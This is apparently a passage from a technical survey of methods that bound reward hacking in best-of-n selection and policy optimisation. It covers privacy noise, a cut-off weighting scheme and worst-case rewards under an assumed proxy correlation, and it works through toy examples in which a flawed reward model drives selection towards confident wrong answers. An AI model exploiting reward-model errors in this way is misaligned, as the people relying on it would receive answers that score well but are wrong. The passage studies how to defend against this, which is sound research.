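*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds random noise to each score before best-of-n selection, to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, which makes the chance of choosing answer i proportional to e^(rᵢ/σ), where rᵢ is the answer's score. A slightly higher score therefore gives an answer only a slightly better chance. If one person's data can change any score by at most D, it can change the probability of any choice by a factor of at most e^(2D/σ).

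This also limits reward hacking. Suppose the reward model's errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, whatever the true quality of the answer. As n grows, the average error of the chosen answer approaches

s²/σ.

Plain selection has no such limit. With s = 1 and answers of equal quality, the average error of its choice is 1.54 for ten candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. With σ = 1, the average error of noisy selection never exceeds 1. The limit is of little use if σ is much smaller than s. At σ = 0.1 it is 10, and plain selection would need more than 10²¹ candidates to reach an average error that large.

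The noise lowers the win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the chosen answer above a random one. Plain selection's win rate approaches 100%, while the noisy version's levels off at Φ(s/(σ√2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For s = σ this is 76%. The formula assumes all answers are equally good, in which case a lower win rate doesn't mean worse answers. When answers differ in quality, the noise also causes the selection to miss some better ones.

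The assumption of normal errors matters more. Suppose all answers are equally good, and the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 correctly but overrates the remaining one by 10 points. The mean squared error is only 0.1, so with σ = 1 the formula gives an average error of 0.1. But the noisy procedure favors the overrated answer over each of the others by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. With enough candidates, it chooses the overrated answer 96% of the time, for an average error of 9.6. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that without normal errors their bound can become exponentially worse as σ shrinks. Their guarantee on true reward also requires many candidates, roughly 10,000 when true rewards range up to 5 and σ is 1.

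A method by Huang, Block and colleagues handles rare, large errors better. It gives no weight to answers whose score r is below a cut-off λ and gives the others a weight of (r − λ)/β, with λ set so that the average weight is 1. Weights therefore rise linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the same example with β = 1, the method chooses the overrated answer 1.1% of the time. Its guarantee needs only the mean squared error and, for a fixed β, doesn't get worse as n grows.

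No selection method can eliminate the shortfall in every case. Let C measure how far a good comparison policy departs from the base policy. For example, C is 16 if the comparison policy chooses only among the best sixteenth of the base policy's answers and keeps their relative probabilities the same. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that when C is at least 16, every selection method has a shortfall of at least ¼√(C × ε²) in the worst case. For C = 16 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.1 points of true reward.

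Jain and colleagues combine this method with privacy noise and compare it with their simpler method. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics problems with 4,096 candidates.

| Reward model | Plain best-of-n | Noisy best-of-n | Cut-off method with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst, 1.4B | −5.18 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, 2B | −1.87 | 1.15 | 1.68 |
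| Llama, 3B | 7.64 | 6.90 | 7.46 |
| Armo, 7B | 6.47 | 5.78 | 6.63 |

Noise prevents the losses with the weaker reward models and slightly lowers performance with the stronger ones. Noisy best-of-n did worse than plain selection in seven of the twelve combinations of reward model and test set. Plain selection's worst result was a loss of 12.74% on university-level questions. With noise, the same combination gained 1.88%.

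### The worst reward consistent with the proxy

Liu and colleagues make no attempt to find out where the reward is wrong. They assume that the proxy, the imperfect reward used in training, has a correlation of ρ with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour. Many reward functions meet this condition, and training looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

maximize over policies: the minimum true reward over all rewards with correlation ρ.

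The minimum has a closed form. Rescale the proxy so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let m be its average under the new policy. The improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at least

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(C − 1 − m²),

where C now measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Suppose the new policy keeps only the tenth of the reference behaviour with the highest proxy reward. C is then 10 and, if the proxy is normally distributed, m is 1.75. With ρ = 0.9 the bound guarantees an improvement of 0.52. With ρ = 0.4 it allows a loss of 1.53, and a guarantee of any improvement requires a correlation of at least about 0.81.

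The bound rises with ρ, so it still holds if the real correlation is higher than assumed but may fail if it is lower. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose ρ. They tried several values for each environment and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose control because those gave the best worst-case results. Values chosen this way are training settings and don't estimate the real correlation.

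The bound also doesn't cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The true reward for such behaviour could be arbitrarily bad, because the correlation doesn't constrain it. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the bound formally applies, but C can become so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

The experiments used simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering, plus a language task in which a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy for one with 8 billion. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. The new method's policies had better worst-case rewards than those of ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, and were competitive on true reward. Part of that advantage is expected because the new method trains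 on the worst-case measure itself. Liu and colleagues also left out of the worst-case figures those runs in which a policy did things the reference policy never did. For a fairer comparison, they sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations for traffic and the pandemic. The new policies usually had higher and steadier averages in that comparison as well.

A variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Developers can use its worst-case weights to see which features the policy is most likely to exploit, and this may be as useful as the bound.

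### Would certificates for text improve these bounds?

The bounds for selection and for correlated rewards depend on how accurate the reward is on the base policy's behaviour and how far the new policy moves from the base policy. A certificate against edits doesn't guarantee that the reward is accurate or that the new policy stays close. Smoothing might lower ε² by averaging out erratic scores, but it has usually made classifiers less accurate, so it could just as well raise ε².

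Certificates could help indirectly. If people check one answer, and neither its score nor its true quality changes much within six edits, then the score's error is also limited for every answer in that range. Smoothing also makes errors easier for testers to find, because a smoothed score can't be far too high on one text and correct on all its neighbours unless true quality jumps there. But the neighbours of a text that the base policy almost never writes are usually just as rare, and a policy writes whole answers, which are often hundreds of edits from any that people have checked.

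Suppose the base policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, two correct and one wrong. The reward model scores both correct kinds perfectly, and each has a valid certificate for six edits. The wrong kind is 300 edits from either correct kind and has no certificate.

| Answer | How often the base policy gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 49.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
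| Correct but brief | 50.0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The root-mean-square error is only 0.028, so the reward model looks excellent in an ordinary test. Best-of-n selection gives these averages:

| Candidates | Score of chosen answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

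The score rises throughout, while true quality peaks early and then collapses. Training would tend towards the same result, because whenever the policy writes the wrong answer, that answer scores above the group's average and the update makes it more likely. Doubling the certified radius around the correct answers would not change any number in the table. Rewarding only certified answers wouldn't reliably help, since wrong answers can also have certificates.

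Gumbel noise helps here, although it doesn't identify the wrong answer. With σ = 0.1 and very many candidates, the system chooses the wrong answer 0.5% of the time, and average true quality is 0.88. With σ = 0.01, it chooses the wrong answer 98% of the time. The scores alone don't show which setting is right, so the developer has to measure the true quality of at least some of the chosen answers.
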